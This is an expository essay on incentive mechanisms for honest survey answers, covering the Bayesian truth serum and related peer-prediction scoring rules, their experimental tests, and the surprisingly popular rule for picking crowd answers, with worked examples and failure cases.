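Experimental philosophers survey people, usually non-philosophers, about thought experiments and philosophical claims. Many of their respondents are online workers who earn the same whatever they answer, so they do best by finishing quickly. *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) proposed that the field adopt the truth serum, and tested it on 402 people with seven questions from published studies. The topics included the moral permissibility of torture, determinism and the correspondence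 theory of truth (roughly, that a statement is true if it matches reality).

The pattern of answers differed between the two groups on four of the seven questions, but not in a consistent direction. On whether a man who learned to change a light bulb by lucky accident really knows how, the share choosing the neutral midpoint rose from 5% to 27%. On the correspondence theory, people moved away from the midpoint. It is hard to say which pattern reflects more honest answers.

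The result also depended on the choice of statistical test. The test behind the main result treats the control group's answers as the exact expected distribution, although they come from a sample of 191 people and so have random error too. A second test, which allows for error in both groups, found differences on only two of the seven questions.

The next attempt was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design before anyone collected data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen put the same seven questions to 706 new people and found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary payment on any of them, though the p-value for one question missed the significance threshold of 0.007 by only six millionths. They count this as a failure to replicate, but note that their study could have missed small effects.

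In a second registered report, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements on touchy subjects such as sexism and the abilities of older workers. The researchers predicted that people in the truth serum groups would admit to more socially undesirable views, but those people admitted to fewer, by about a third of a standard deviation. Paying one group part of its bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers really did pay, made no detectable difference.

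Telling people that an algorithm is judging them may make them more careful about how they come across. Neville and Williams also concede that they may have misjudged which answers are undesirable. A respondent who thinks harder about whether younger people are more productive might sincerely conclude that they aren't.

The method has succeeded most clearly on tasks where people have an obvious reason to lie about a plain fact. It has done much worse on opinions, which Prelec designed it for. In a review of the field, Lehmann describes the evidence that such mechanisms affect truth-telling as limited and generally weak.

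### Payment or announcement

Almost all of these experiments changed two things at once. Researchers told the truth serum group that honest answers would earn more, then paid them according to a formula that nobody had explained to them. Schoenegger says the 2021 experiment tested the instructions and not the scoring. The survey of psychologists couldn't separate the effects of the instructions and the scoring either.

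Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment that did. They paid 27 people by their information scores without mentioning honesty or explaining where the payments came from. After each item, the respondents saw what their answer had earned. Overall they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, between the earlier control group's 24% and the truth serum group's 13%. They improved as they went along, however, and over the last 15 items they claimed fewer inventions than either of the earlier groups. (Only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.)

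This is good evidence that the payments can change behaviour on their own, though from a very small sample. People may have learned only that claiming to know obscure names loses money, rather than learning to be honest. They also had 60 similar questions to learn from, with fixed scores taken from an earlier group. Respondents couldn't learn this way in a survey that asks each question once and pays at the end.

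Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments suggests that the announcement, rather than the scores, changed people's answers. They asked 114 people, divided into four groups, to vote on donating $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was real and 76% when it was hypothetical. When the vote was hypothetical and people were told that truthful answers would earn more, support fell to 47%, or to 50% among those who had first practised on the recognition task. The scores can't have caused this shift, because people voted before seeing any scores and moved away from the answer that paid more. In the group without practice, voting in favour had an information score of +0.35, against −0.10 for voting against.

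Frank and colleagues compared a group that only heard about the algorithm with a group that also saw the current score of every option before choosing. The two groups' reports of individual dice rolls didn't differ significantly. The comparison isn't very clean, because people who saw the scores could pick the highest one whatever they rolled. Extra pay without the message about the algorithm didn't make people more honest, so money alone doesn't explain the gain in honesty.

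Schoenegger and Verheyen's experiment most neatly separates the effects of the truth serum's components. One control group could win the same £1 bonus for ranking in the top third of information scores, but was told only that the researchers would give answers a "quality score". This group also made its predictions at the end instead of after each question. Its answers differed from the truth serum group's on two of the seven questions, and on none under the stricter tests. Another group made predictions alongside its answers for no bonus, and differed from ordinary respondents on one question. Asking people what others think may change their own answers, which would be a problem for any method that asks for predictions.

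The obvious missing experiment is to promise a reward for honesty and then hand out the bonuses at random, but that would deceive the respondents, which economists' professional norms forbid. On the evidence so far, most of the effect in a one-off survey probably comes from announcing the reward, and the scoring matters only where people can see what their answers earn. If so, a survey could get much of the benefit from any honesty score that respondents believed in, at least until they found out how it worked.

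Most of these studies also gave a fixed bonus to the top third or half of scorers, whereas Prelec's proof is about maximising the expected score.

### Small groups

Other problems come from the truth serum's scoring rule itself, and theorists have designed alternatives to deal with them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original peer prediction method works with as few as two people, but only if the scorer knows the common prior. Later rules remove this requirement in different ways.

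The truth serum manages by asking for forecasts, but in a small group it can reward lying. Witkowski and Parkes designed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for questions with two possible answers and at least three respondents. Suppose the three are Alice, Bob and Carol. Each gives an answer and a forecast, as before. To score Alice, the rule takes Bob's forecast and shifts it in the direction of Alice's answer, then checks the result against what Carol said:

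- Shifted forecast = Bob's forecast of "yes" + δ if Alice answers "yes", or − δ if she answers "no"
- δ = Bob's forecast or 1 minus Bob's forecast, whichever is smaller
- Alice's score = Q(shifted forecast) + Q(Alice's own forecast)
- Q(f) = 2f − f² if Carol answers "yes", and 1 − f² if Carol answers "no"

Q is a quadratic proper scoring rule, so Alice should make her own forecast honestly. The first term is what rewards an honest answer.

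In the Philadelphia question, people with the impression "yes" forecast that 78% will answer "yes", and people with the impression "no" forecast 66%. Alice's impression is "no" and Bob's is "yes", so Bob's forecast is 78% and δ is 22%. If Alice answers "no", the shifted forecast is 56%, and if she answers "yes", it is 100%. Someone who knew both impressions would put the chance of Carol answering "yes" at 68%. Alice's honest answer, "no", puts the shifted forecast 12 points from that figure, compared with 32 points if she lies.

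Under a quadratic rule, the expected loss is the square of this distance, so being closer is always better. Alice doesn't know Bob's impression, but whatever it is, her own "no" makes a "yes" from Carol less likely than Bob forecast, so the forecast shifted downwards is always the closer of the two. Averaged over both possibilities for Bob, Alice expects 0.74 from the first term if she answers "no" and 0.66 if she answers "yes". In the three-person example from the previous section, where the original rule rewarded lying, Witkowski and Parkes calculate 0.79 for honesty and 0.66 for lying.

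The total score is always between 0 and 2, even if a respondent forecasts 0% or 100%, so nobody owes money. A 2013 extension by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings handles questions with more than two possible answers, but it requires further assumptions about what respondents believe.

The robust rule still needs the common prior. If Alice thinks Bob is a "yes" person who will nevertheless forecast 50%, the rule will shift his forecast to 0% or 100%, depending on her answer. She puts the chance that Carol says "yes" at 68%, which is closer to 100%, so she does better by falsely answering "yes". Witkowski and Parkes have another method that drops the common prior, but it needs a forecast from each person before and after they get their evidence. That can work for a hotel that a guest hasn't visited yet, but not for an opinion that the respondent already holds.

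### The burden of a second report

Forecasting is tedious, especially with seven possible answers whose percentages have to add up to 100. In Schoenegger's experiment, the truth serum group took 13.6 minutes on average and the control group 8.3. The bonuses raised the cost of 200 respondents from £210 to about £304. (Schoenegger calls this an increase of about 30%, but that is the bonuses' share of the new total. The increase is 45%.)

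Weaver and Prelec suggest asking only a small random sample for forecasts and using those to score everybody. Dropping forecasts altogether is harder. Witkowski and Parkes cite a 2011 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that no rule can make honesty an equilibrium if it collects only answers and the scorer doesn't know the prior.

In the Peer Truth Serum, it is a published table of how common each answer is, perhaps from earlier respondents. The rule pays for matching another respondent chosen at random, and pays more for rarer answers:

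- Payment = 1 ÷ published share of the answer if the other respondent gave the same answer, and 0 otherwise

Before consulting their impressions, the Philadelphia respondents expect 75% of answers to be "yes" and 25% to be "no". If these are the published shares, a match on "yes" earns 1.33 and a match on "no" earns 4.

| Impression | Expected payment for "yes" | Expected payment for "no" |
|---|---|---|
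| "Yes" | 0.78 × 1.33 = 1.04 | 0.22 × 4 = 0.88 |
| "No" | 0.66 × 1.33 = 0.88 | 0.34 × 4 = 1.36 |

Honesty pays best for both, because the higher price for a rare match removes the "no" person's reason to lie.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes the rule as needing only a common prior and a restriction on how people update it: a person's own impression must raise the probability of the matching answer by a larger proportion than that of any other answer. This is easy to satisfy with two answers but can fail with three. Suppose past guests have rated a hotel "excellent" 10% of the time, "good" 50% and "poor" 40%. After a good stay, a guest might expect 12% "excellent", 55% "good" and 33% "poor". The expected payment is then 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.10 for honestly answering "good" and 0.12 ÷ 0.1 = 1.20 for answering "excellent", so the guest does better by exaggerating.

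### Agreed lying

Under the Peer Truth Serum, respondents can also score higher by coordinating their answers than by answering honestly. If all the Philadelphia respondents agree to answer "no", and the published shares stay as they are, everyone gets 4, compared with an average of 1.12 for an honest group.

Multi-task rules deal with this kind of collusion by asking each person several similar questions. In the best-known version, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, two respondents gain a point if they agree on a question they both answered. They lose a point if one person's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. Agreement on the same question suggests that both people know something about it, but two people who simply tend to say "yes" will also agree across different questions, so the penalty offsets their gain.

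Respondents might judge a long list of statements, each saying that some city is the capital of some state. Half are true, and a respondent thinks a statement is true with the usual probabilities, 90% if it is and 60% if it isn't. Two respondents gain a point when they agree on the same statement and lose a point when their answers to two different statements match. If they are honest, the first happens 67% of the time and the second 62.5%, so they average 0.045 points. If they both say "yes" to everything, the gain and the loss always cancel and they score zero. Unanimous lying now scores lower than honesty, and the scorer needs neither forecasts nor the prior.

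The margin is small, though, and the guarantee covers only people who treat all the questions alike. Suppose the respondents agree to answer "yes" whenever the city's name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half the names do. Any two respondents' answers then always match on the same statement and match half the time on different ones, which earns them 0.5 points, about eleven times as much as honesty. This can happen without explicit agreement if some superficial feature of the questions is easier to judge than the answer. Swapping every "yes" for "no" still earns the same as honesty, as it does under the truth serum. The rule also doesn't work with only one question.

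### Difficulty of explanation

Few survey respondents could follow the reasoning behind the logarithm of a geometric mean. Weaver and Prelec left the formula out of their instructions and think explaining it might do more harm than good, by confusing people or encouraging them to game it. They may be right. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a different, widely used scoring rule on a task where respondents had been given the correct probability. When the researchers explained the incentives transparently, over 40% of reports were wrong.

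If the formula is kept secret, respondents have to trust that it rewards honesty. Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec, Blake Riley and Benjamin Tereick proposed in 2019, is simple enough to describe to them. Respondents give an answer and a forecast, and the scorer grades the forecasts with an ordinary proper scoring rule. A respondent's pay depends partly on their own forecast and partly on the average grade of the other people who chose the same answer.

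A respondent therefore wants to be in the group with the best forecasts. A "no" person expects 66% of people to answer "yes" and thinks the other "no" people will forecast the same. Under the logarithmic rule, this person expects those forecasts to score −0.641 and the "yes" people's forecasts of 78% to score −0.679, so they prefer to be in the "no" group. By the same reasoning, a "yes" person prefers the "yes" group.

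The respondent doesn't have to work out the population's average forecast, or why a minority answer might be surprisingly common. But the difference of 0.038 is small, and only part of the pay depends on it. The argument also assumes that people who share an answer make the same forecast, but real respondents don't. Someone who suspects that people who chose the other answer are better informed has a reason to give that answer instead.

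### The rules compared

In the table, "equilibrium" is short for "truthful equilibrium".

| Rule | What it asks for | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | An answer | A common prior that the scorer knows | Equilibrium with two or more people |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a forecast | A common prior, which the scorer needn't know, and a large group | Equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher average information score |
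| Robust Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a forecast | A common prior and two possible answers | Equilibrium with three or more people, and no negative payments |
| Peer Truth Serum | An answer | Published shares that everyone accepts as the prior, and a limit on how people update | Equilibrium, but agreed lying can pay more |
| Multi-task rules (two-answer version) | Answers to several similar questions | People treat the questions alike, and impressions of the same question are positively correlated | Equilibrium, and giving the same answer to everything pays less than honesty |
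| Choice matching | An answer and a forecast | People who share an answer forecast alike, and differently from everyone else | Equilibrium, if every answer has other takers |

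## The surprisingly popular answer

The rules in the table above decide what to pay each respondent. Someone who has consulted a panel of doctors usually wants a single answer to act on. The surprisingly popular rule chooses one, using the same answers and forecasts that the truth serum collects:

1. The analyst calculates each answer's actual share and the ordinary average of everybody's forecasts for it.
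2. The analyst chooses the answer whose actual share most exceeds its average forecast.

In the Philadelphia example, 60% of respondents answer "yes" and forecast 78% "yes", while 40% answer "no" and forecast 66% "yes":

- Average forecast for "yes" = 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%, against an actual share of 60%
- Average forecast for "no" = 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 34% = 26.8%, against an actual share of 40%

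"Yes" wins the vote by 20 points but falls 13.2 points short of its average forecast, so the rule chooses "no", the correct answer. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have answered "yes" against an average forecast of 76.8%, and the rule would have chosen "yes".

The truth serum makes nearly the same comparison, using a logarithm and a geometric mean, but it scores each person, whereas the surprisingly popular rule chooses one answer for the whole group. Nobody's pay has to depend on that answer, and a researcher can use either method without the other. In a survey of favourite ice cream flavours, for example, choosing a winning answer would be pointless, but the researcher could still use truth serum scores to pay respondents.

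The truth serum can also help protect the surprisingly popular method from manipulation. Someone who wants "yes" to win can help it by deliberately forecasting too low a "yes" share. If 17 of every 100 Philadelphia respondents, all of whom answered "yes", forecast 0% instead of 78%, the average forecast drops to 59.9% and "yes" wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with truth serum payments, which penalize inaccurate forecasts and should deter people who care more about the money than about which answer wins.

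Under this rule, "yes" needs more than three quarters of the vote to win, instead of more than half. If a share y of the respondents answer "yes", the average forecast is 66% plus 12% × y, and y is larger than this only when it is above 75%. This is exactly the "yes" share people expected before consulting their impressions, so the rule in effect tests whether "yes" got more votes than people expected.

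### Proof for two answers

The rule always gives the correct answer when there are two possible answers and a large group of ideal respondents. The proof uses the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and a counterfactual world where it is.

1. The correct answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would in the counterfactual one. People answer "no" when they give it a probability above some cutoff, and everyone else gives it less. The prior probability of "no" is an average over both groups, so the "no" people must on average be above the prior. By Bayes' rule, the "no" share in the actual world divided by the "no" share in the counterfactual world equals the odds that "no" people give to "no", divided by the prior odds. This ratio is therefore greater than one. In the example, the shares are 40% and 10%, and the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1.

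2. Every forecast is a weighted average of those two shares, because respondents don't know which world they are in and weight each by its probability. A "no" person's forecast of 34% for "no" and a "yes" person's 22% both lie between 10% and 40%.

3. A weighted average of 40% and 10% is below 40% unless all the weight is on the 40%. Anyone who isn't certain of the right answer therefore forecasts too low a share for it, and nobody forecasts too high a share. The average forecast for the correct answer must be below its actual share.

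4. The two shares add up to 100%, and so do the two forecasts. If the correct answer beats its forecast, the wrong answer must fall short by the same amount.

The theorem requires that not everyone votes for the correct answer, since in a unanimous group that answer's share of the vote may be no higher than predicted. Like the truth serum, it also requires the common prior and conditional independence, but it doesn't require the majority to be right.

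McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, compare the surprisingly popular rule with a modern version of Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that in each possible world the most common impression is the correct one. The surprisingly popular rule requires only that the "yes" impression be more common in the world where "yes" is true than in the world where it is false. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts widely known evidence with evidence that only small groups have. Everybody knows that Philadelphia is big and famous, which produces "yes" votes whether or not it is the capital of Pennsylvania, but fewer people know about Harrisburg.

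The cutoff in step 1 doesn't have to be 50%. A doctor might sensibly call a tumour malignant if there is a 20% chance that it is. In the tumour example from the first section, 65% of doctors answer "malignant" when the tumour is benign and 90% do when it is malignant. Their average forecast of that share will be between those figures, so when the tumour is benign, the actual 65% is below the forecast and the rule gives "benign".

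### Imperfect forecasts

The version of the proof in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) shows that the result depends mainly on the average forecast lying between the shares in the two worlds. Its exact position between them matters little, so respondents can make some mistakes without changing the verdict.

| How Philadelphia respondents forecast | Average forecast for "no" (actual share 40%) |
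|---|---|
| Weigh both worlds correctly | 26.8% |
| Consider only the world they think more likely | 22% |
| Ignore their own impression and use the prior | 25% |

Real respondents make mistakes like the last one. McCoy found that 50% to 75% of respondents, depending on the study, gave their own answer too little weight when they predicted other people's answers.

Respondents who find the forecast too difficult may write 50%. This pulls the rule towards majority voting, and if everybody does it, the two give the same answer. In the Philadelphia example, the rule still gives "no" as long as fewer than about 57% of respondents do this, assuming "yes" and "no" respondents are equally likely to do it.

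The guarantee covers only the best answer given the evidence that respondents have. Prelec and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether something is more likely than not given current evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the rule can correctly identify the answer the evidence supports, but that answer may still be false.

### Why votes and confidence are not enough

A more familiar way to correct a mistaken majority is to ask people how sure they are and give more weight to the confident ones. This wouldn't have worked for the Philadelphia question, because when Prelec and colleagues asked people the question, those who answered "yes" and those who answered "no" were about equally confident.

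They also proved more generally that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with infinitely many respondents who all reason perfectly. Their example uses the questions of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is not) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The figures for Philadelphia are again invented and differ from those used so far.

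| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that it is the capital | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share answering "yes" if it is the capital | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share answering "yes" if it is not | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share answering "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of people answering "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of people answering "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average forecast for "yes" | 81% | 42% |

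The confidence figures follow from Bayes' rule. For Philadelphia, dividing 36 imaginary people among the possible worlds in proportion to the prior puts 21 where it is the capital and 15 where it isn't. In the first group 20 people lean "yes", and in the second 10 do, so a person who leans "yes" is right in 20 cases out of 30, or 2/3. For Columbia, 8 of the 12 people in the world where it is the capital lean "yes", as do 4 of the 24 in the world where it isn't, so such a person is right in 8 cases out of 12, which is also 2/3.

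An analyst who sees only votes and confidence receives the same data for both questions, so any fixed rule must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Majority voting gives "yes" both times, and choosing the answer with the highest average confidence gives "no" both times. Averaging everyone's probability for "yes" gives exactly 50% for each question, which favors neither answer.

The forecasts distinguish the two cases. Two thirds is well below the 81% that people forecast for Philadelphia and well above the 42% they forecast for Columbia, so the surprisingly popular rule gets both right.

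Whatever the votes and confidence levels, an analyst can pick any answer that nobody has ruled out and invent a prior that makes it correct. By Bayes' rule, the share of people expected to have each impression must be proportional to its actual share divided by the probability that those people give to the correct answer. If the analyst wants "no" to be correct, the "yes" impression gets (2/3) ÷ (1/3) = 2 and the "no" impression gets (1/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.4, so people must have expected 2 ÷ 2.4, or 5/6, to lean "yes", as in the Philadelphia column. If the analyst wants "yes" to be correct, the same calculation gives 1 and 2, so people must have expected only 1/3 to lean "yes", as in the Columbia column.

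### More than two answers

With three or more answers, several of them can beat their forecasts at once, and the one that does so by the most points may be wrong. Suppose the question is which of three cities is the capital of Pennsylvania, and respondents start out thinking each equally likely. The percentages are invented:

| If the capital is | Lean Harrisburg | Lean Philadelphia | Lean Pittsburgh |
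|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Philadelphia | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Pittsburgh | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Respondents weigh the three rows by how likely they think each city is, and each votes for the city they lean towards. Harrisburg really is the capital, so the actual shares are those in the first row:

| | Harrisburg | Philadelphia | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 10% | 70% | 20% |
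| Average forecast | 6.9% | 59.6% | 33.4% |
| Difference | +3.1 | +10.4 | −13.4 |
| Prediction-normalized vote | 1.50 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

Philadelphia beats its forecast by the most points, mainly because Pittsburgh does so badly. Prelec and colleagues deal with this by breaking the forecasts down by the forecaster's own answer. The last row of the table shows the result, which they call the prediction-normalized vote:

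- Prediction-normalized vote for k = actual share of k × the sum, over every answer i, of (forecast for i by people who answered k ÷ forecast for k by people who answered i)

People who answered "Harrisburg" forecast 57.5% for Philadelphia and 35% for Pittsburgh. The forecast for Harrisburg was 7.2% among people who answered "Philadelphia" and 5.8% among people who answered "Pittsburgh". The ratios are 57.5/7.2 ≈ 8 and 35/5.8 ≈ 6, plus 1 for Harrisburg compared with itself, so Harrisburg's vote is 0.10 × (8 + 6 + 1) = 1.5.

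By Bayes' rule, each ratio equals the share people expected for i, before consulting their impressions, divided by the share they expected for k. The expected shares add to one, so the ratios sum to 1 divided by the expected share of k. The prediction-normalized vote is therefore the actual share divided by the share expected beforehand. Harrisburg's expected share was 6.7%, and its actual share was 10%. In the two-answer example, the formula gives 1.6 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes", the same ratios as in the analysis of truth serum scores.

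McCoy shows that, with ideal respondents, the people who gave the surprisingly popular answer have a higher average truth serum score than those who gave any other answer.

The method also assumes that people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than people who choose any other answer do. This assumption can fail. Suppose A's supporters give A a 40% chance and B and C 30% each, while B's supporters give B 55% and A 45%. If A is true, B's supporters gave the truth a higher probability than A's supporters did, and the method can choose B. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) gives a full example of this sort, in which both the simple comparison and the prediction-normalized vote choose the wrong answer.

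Dividing by small forecasts also makes the result sensitive to small changes in them. If the Philadelphia people in the table had forecast 10% for Harrisburg instead of 7.2%, Harrisburg's vote would have dropped to about 1.28 and Philadelphia's would have risen to 1.35, so the method would have picked Philadelphia.

McCoy tested the version of the method for questions with several possible answers on ten trick questions. In one, Mary's mother has four children, the youngest three are called Spring, Summer and Autumn, and people had to name the oldest, who is Mary. Each of 285 online workers saw one question, named the three answers they expected to be most common, and predicted what percentage of people would give each. McCoy divided any remaining percentage equally among the other answers that people gave. The method was right on all ten questions, while majority voting and confidence-weighted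 voting each got three wrong. McCoy points out that ten questions are too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

All of this assumes that there are as many possible impressions as answers. If there are fewer impressions, respondents must also report how probable they think each answer is. For example, a coin may favour heads by 2 to 1, favour tails by 2 to 1, or be fair. If it is fair and each respondent sees one toss, half report heads and half report tails. Neither result indicates a fair coin, and everyone gives that answer a probability of one third whichever result they saw. But the analyst can use the reported probabilities and forecasts to calculate how often each coin should produce heads, and only the fair coin matches the even split. The 2017 paper asserted the general result based on this example. Prelec and McCoy (2022) returned to it in *General identifiability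 of possible world models for crowd wisdom*. According to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), that paper covers any number of impressions and answers.

Chen and colleagues have a different method for the same problem. Everyone reports a probability for each answer, and some people also forecast the group's average probability. In the two-answer Philadelphia example, "yes" people give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and forecast a group average of 0.512. "No" people give "yes" a probability of 0.2 and forecast 0.464. A straight line through these two points gives a forecast of 0.56 for someone certain of "yes" and 0.44 for someone certain of "no". The actual average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, which matches the forecast for "no", so Philadelphia isn't the capital. With more answers, the analyst needs at least as many forecasters as answers, and their beliefs must differ enough for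 the equations to have a single solution.

The method can also require too many forecasts. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) considers questions where the answer is a ranking. Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, and nobody will forecast how popular each one is.

### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the two-answer rule on questions whose answers they knew. No participant received truth serum payments, so the experiments test the selection rule, not the incentive.

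| Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|
| 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 other people at MIT, as separate groups | Is the largest city in each of the 50 US states its capital? |
| 39 workers on Mechanical Turk | Are 80 general knowledge statements true or false? |
| 25 dermatologists | Are the skin lesions in 80 images benign or malignant? |
| 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, as separate groups | Are 90 twentieth-century artworks priced above $30,000? |

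Biopsies had already established which lesions were malignant. Each dermatologist judged 60 of the images. For the artworks, respondents chose one of four price ranges, which the researchers combined into two. The questions totaled 490, counting each group's separately.

Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across the 490 questions. On the questions where they had also asked people how confident they were, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. The second difference was not statistically significant.

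The published figures for confidence are inconsistent. The 2017 paper says they cover 290 questions, but the three studies it lists as measuring confidence had 50, 80 and 80 questions, for a total of 210. McCoy's thesis also gives 210, and it reports a reduction of 21.1% against the confidence-weighted vote instead of 24.2%. The 22.2% figure is the same in both. The conclusion doesn't change, but 21.1% is probably safer to quote.

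Error rates can mislead when one answer is correct more often than the other. Only 30 of the 90 artworks cost more than $30,000, so someone who always said "cheap" would be right two thirds of the time without knowing anything about art. Prelec and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the truth beyond what chance would produce. This person's kappa would be zero. The surprisingly popular rule had the highest kappa in every study.

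In simulations with ideal respondents and randomly generated questions, individuals were right 75% of the time and the majority 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost never wrong in large groups. But in simulated studies with 30 respondents and 50 questions, the rule's advantage over the majority was statistically significant only about 40% of the time, so a single small experiment could easily miss a real improvement.

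### Where the rule helped

On the state capitals, the rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority. On general knowledge, it made only 14% fewer.

The forecasts help explain the difference. For each subject, the paper reports the average forecast by people who gave an answer and by people who didn't. The last column below uses these averages to repeat the calculation that gave a threshold of 75% for Philadelphia. It is only a rough guide, because the actual threshold varies from question to question.

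| Subject and answer | Forecast by people who gave this answer | Forecast by everyone else | Share of votes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, "true" | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| General knowledge, "true" | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions, "malignant" | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art, students, "above $30,000" | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals, "above $30,000" | 53% | 14% | 23% |

For general knowledge, the threshold is almost the same as for majority voting. The average forecast was between 40% and 60% on 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. People may have had little idea what others knew about subjects such as the Volga or the currency of Switzerland. The rule could therefore rarely overrule the majority, even though the majority was often wrong. The researchers had picked the statements so that, in pilot tests, the majority was right on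 39, wrong on 39 and tied on two.

In the art studies, majority votes called too few works expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knows that expensive works are rare and sensibly leans towards a low price. A vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, so the shared knowledge outweighs what individuals have noticed about the particular painting. The surprisingly popular rule removed the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for "expensive" to about a quarter.

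For the state capitals, the opposite adjustment helped, which was to require more votes for "true". Only 17 of the 50 cities are capitals, and people were too ready to answer "true". McCoy also compared the three groups' mistakes. Majority voting got several of the same states wrong in all three groups, while the surprisingly popular rule made few errors, and these were on different states in different groups.

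Some of the rule's gain may come from a general shift in the threshold rather than from the forecasts on each question. Someone who knew that few of the cities were capitals could have required a 64% vote for "true" on every question, and might have done nearly as well. The 2017 paper doesn't compare the rule with a fixed threshold. But the rule gets its threshold from the respondents, so the analyst can use it on a single question without knowing which way people tend to err.

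## When the surprisingly popular answer is wrong

The proof in the last section assumes a large group, only two possible worlds, forecasts that lie between the vote shares in those worlds, and votes that depend on which world is real. Each of these assumptions can fail, and each failure makes the rule fail in a different way. The figures in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named study.

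### Questions that are too easy

Suppose 95% of respondents answer a question correctly and forecast that 98% of people will agree with them. The other 5% know they are in a minority and forecast that 78% will give the correct answer. The average forecast for the correct answer is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 78% = 97%. Its actual share is two points lower, so the rule selects the wrong answer, which only 5% of people gave.

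Ideal respondents never overestimate the share of people who will choose the correct answer. But on an easy question, almost everyone is almost certain which answer is correct, so if 95% choose it, even the ideal average forecast could be barely below 95%. Overestimating by two points would then make the method pick the wrong answer. On the Philadelphia question, that would take an error of more than 13 points.

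A small group can fail this way even when its forecasts are perfect. If 97% of the public know an answer and everybody forecasts 97%, a random group of 20 has a 46% chance of including somebody who gets it wrong. One person is 5% of the group, which is more than the forecast 3%, so the rule gives the wrong answer almost half the time, while a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) applied the rule to American football in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, and their later *Corrigendum* includes a game it got wrong. Before the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of respondents picked the Browns, while the average forecast was that 20% would. The rule therefore selected the Browns, but the Steelers won.

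An analyst could refuse to overrule a big majority when the surprise is this small. In the simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, while a 55% majority did little better than chance. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the surprise needed to overrule a majority.

### Forecasts pulled towards 50%

If everybody forecasts 50%, any majority exceeds its forecast and the rule repeats the vote. Forecasts that are only partly shifted towards 50% can cause the same error. Suppose 70% of people give the wrong answer and the honest average forecast for it is 76%. If everyone shifts their forecast a quarter of the way towards 50%, the average drops to 69.5%, below the 70% who chose it, and the rule selects the wrong answer.

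On the easy question, the same tendency to forecast too close to 50% helps. Moving the average of 97% a tenth of the way towards 50% lowers it to 92.3%, and the rule then gives the correct answer. Such forecasts favour the majority answer whether or not it is correct, so the analyst may learn nothing new when the rule agrees with the vote. It is worth checking whether the forecasts rise and fall with the votes from one question to the next. In the football study, the correlation between the agreement people expected and the agreement they got was only about 0.3.

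### More possible worlds than answers

The surprisingly popular answer can be wrong when a single answer covers several situations in which people would vote differently. With only two possible worlds, it does no harm for respondents to have more kinds of evidence than there are answers, because the proof by Prelec and colleagues allows any number of kinds.

Suppose doctors have to say whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant, and they all know these figures:

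| Kind of lesion | Number in every 100 | Doctors who lean "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | 60 | 90% |
| Odd-looking benign | 20 | 60% |
| Malignant | 20 | 20% |

If one random doctor looks at each of the 100 lesions, we can expect 70 "benign" impressions, of which 54 are of ordinary lesions, 12 of odd-looking ones and 4 of malignant ones. A doctor who leans "benign" therefore gives the three kinds probabilities of 54/70, 12/70 and 4/70, and forecasts that 81% of doctors will answer "benign". The other 30 impressions are "malignant", split 6, 8 and 16 across the same three kinds. A doctor who leans "malignant" thinks the lesion is slightly more likely than not to be malignant (16/30), and forecasts that 45% will answer "benign".

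Now suppose the lesion is benign but looks odd. A 60% majority correctly answers "benign", but the average forecast of that share is 0.6 × 80.9% + 0.4 × 44.7% = 66.4%, so the rule chooses "malignant".

These doctors reasoned perfectly. In the two-world proof, the actual share is always at one end of the range of possible shares, so the forecasts can only miss it in one direction. Here the actual share of 60% is in the middle, and most doctors expected an easier lesion. The majority is right on all 100 lesions, while the surprisingly popular rule is right on about 80.

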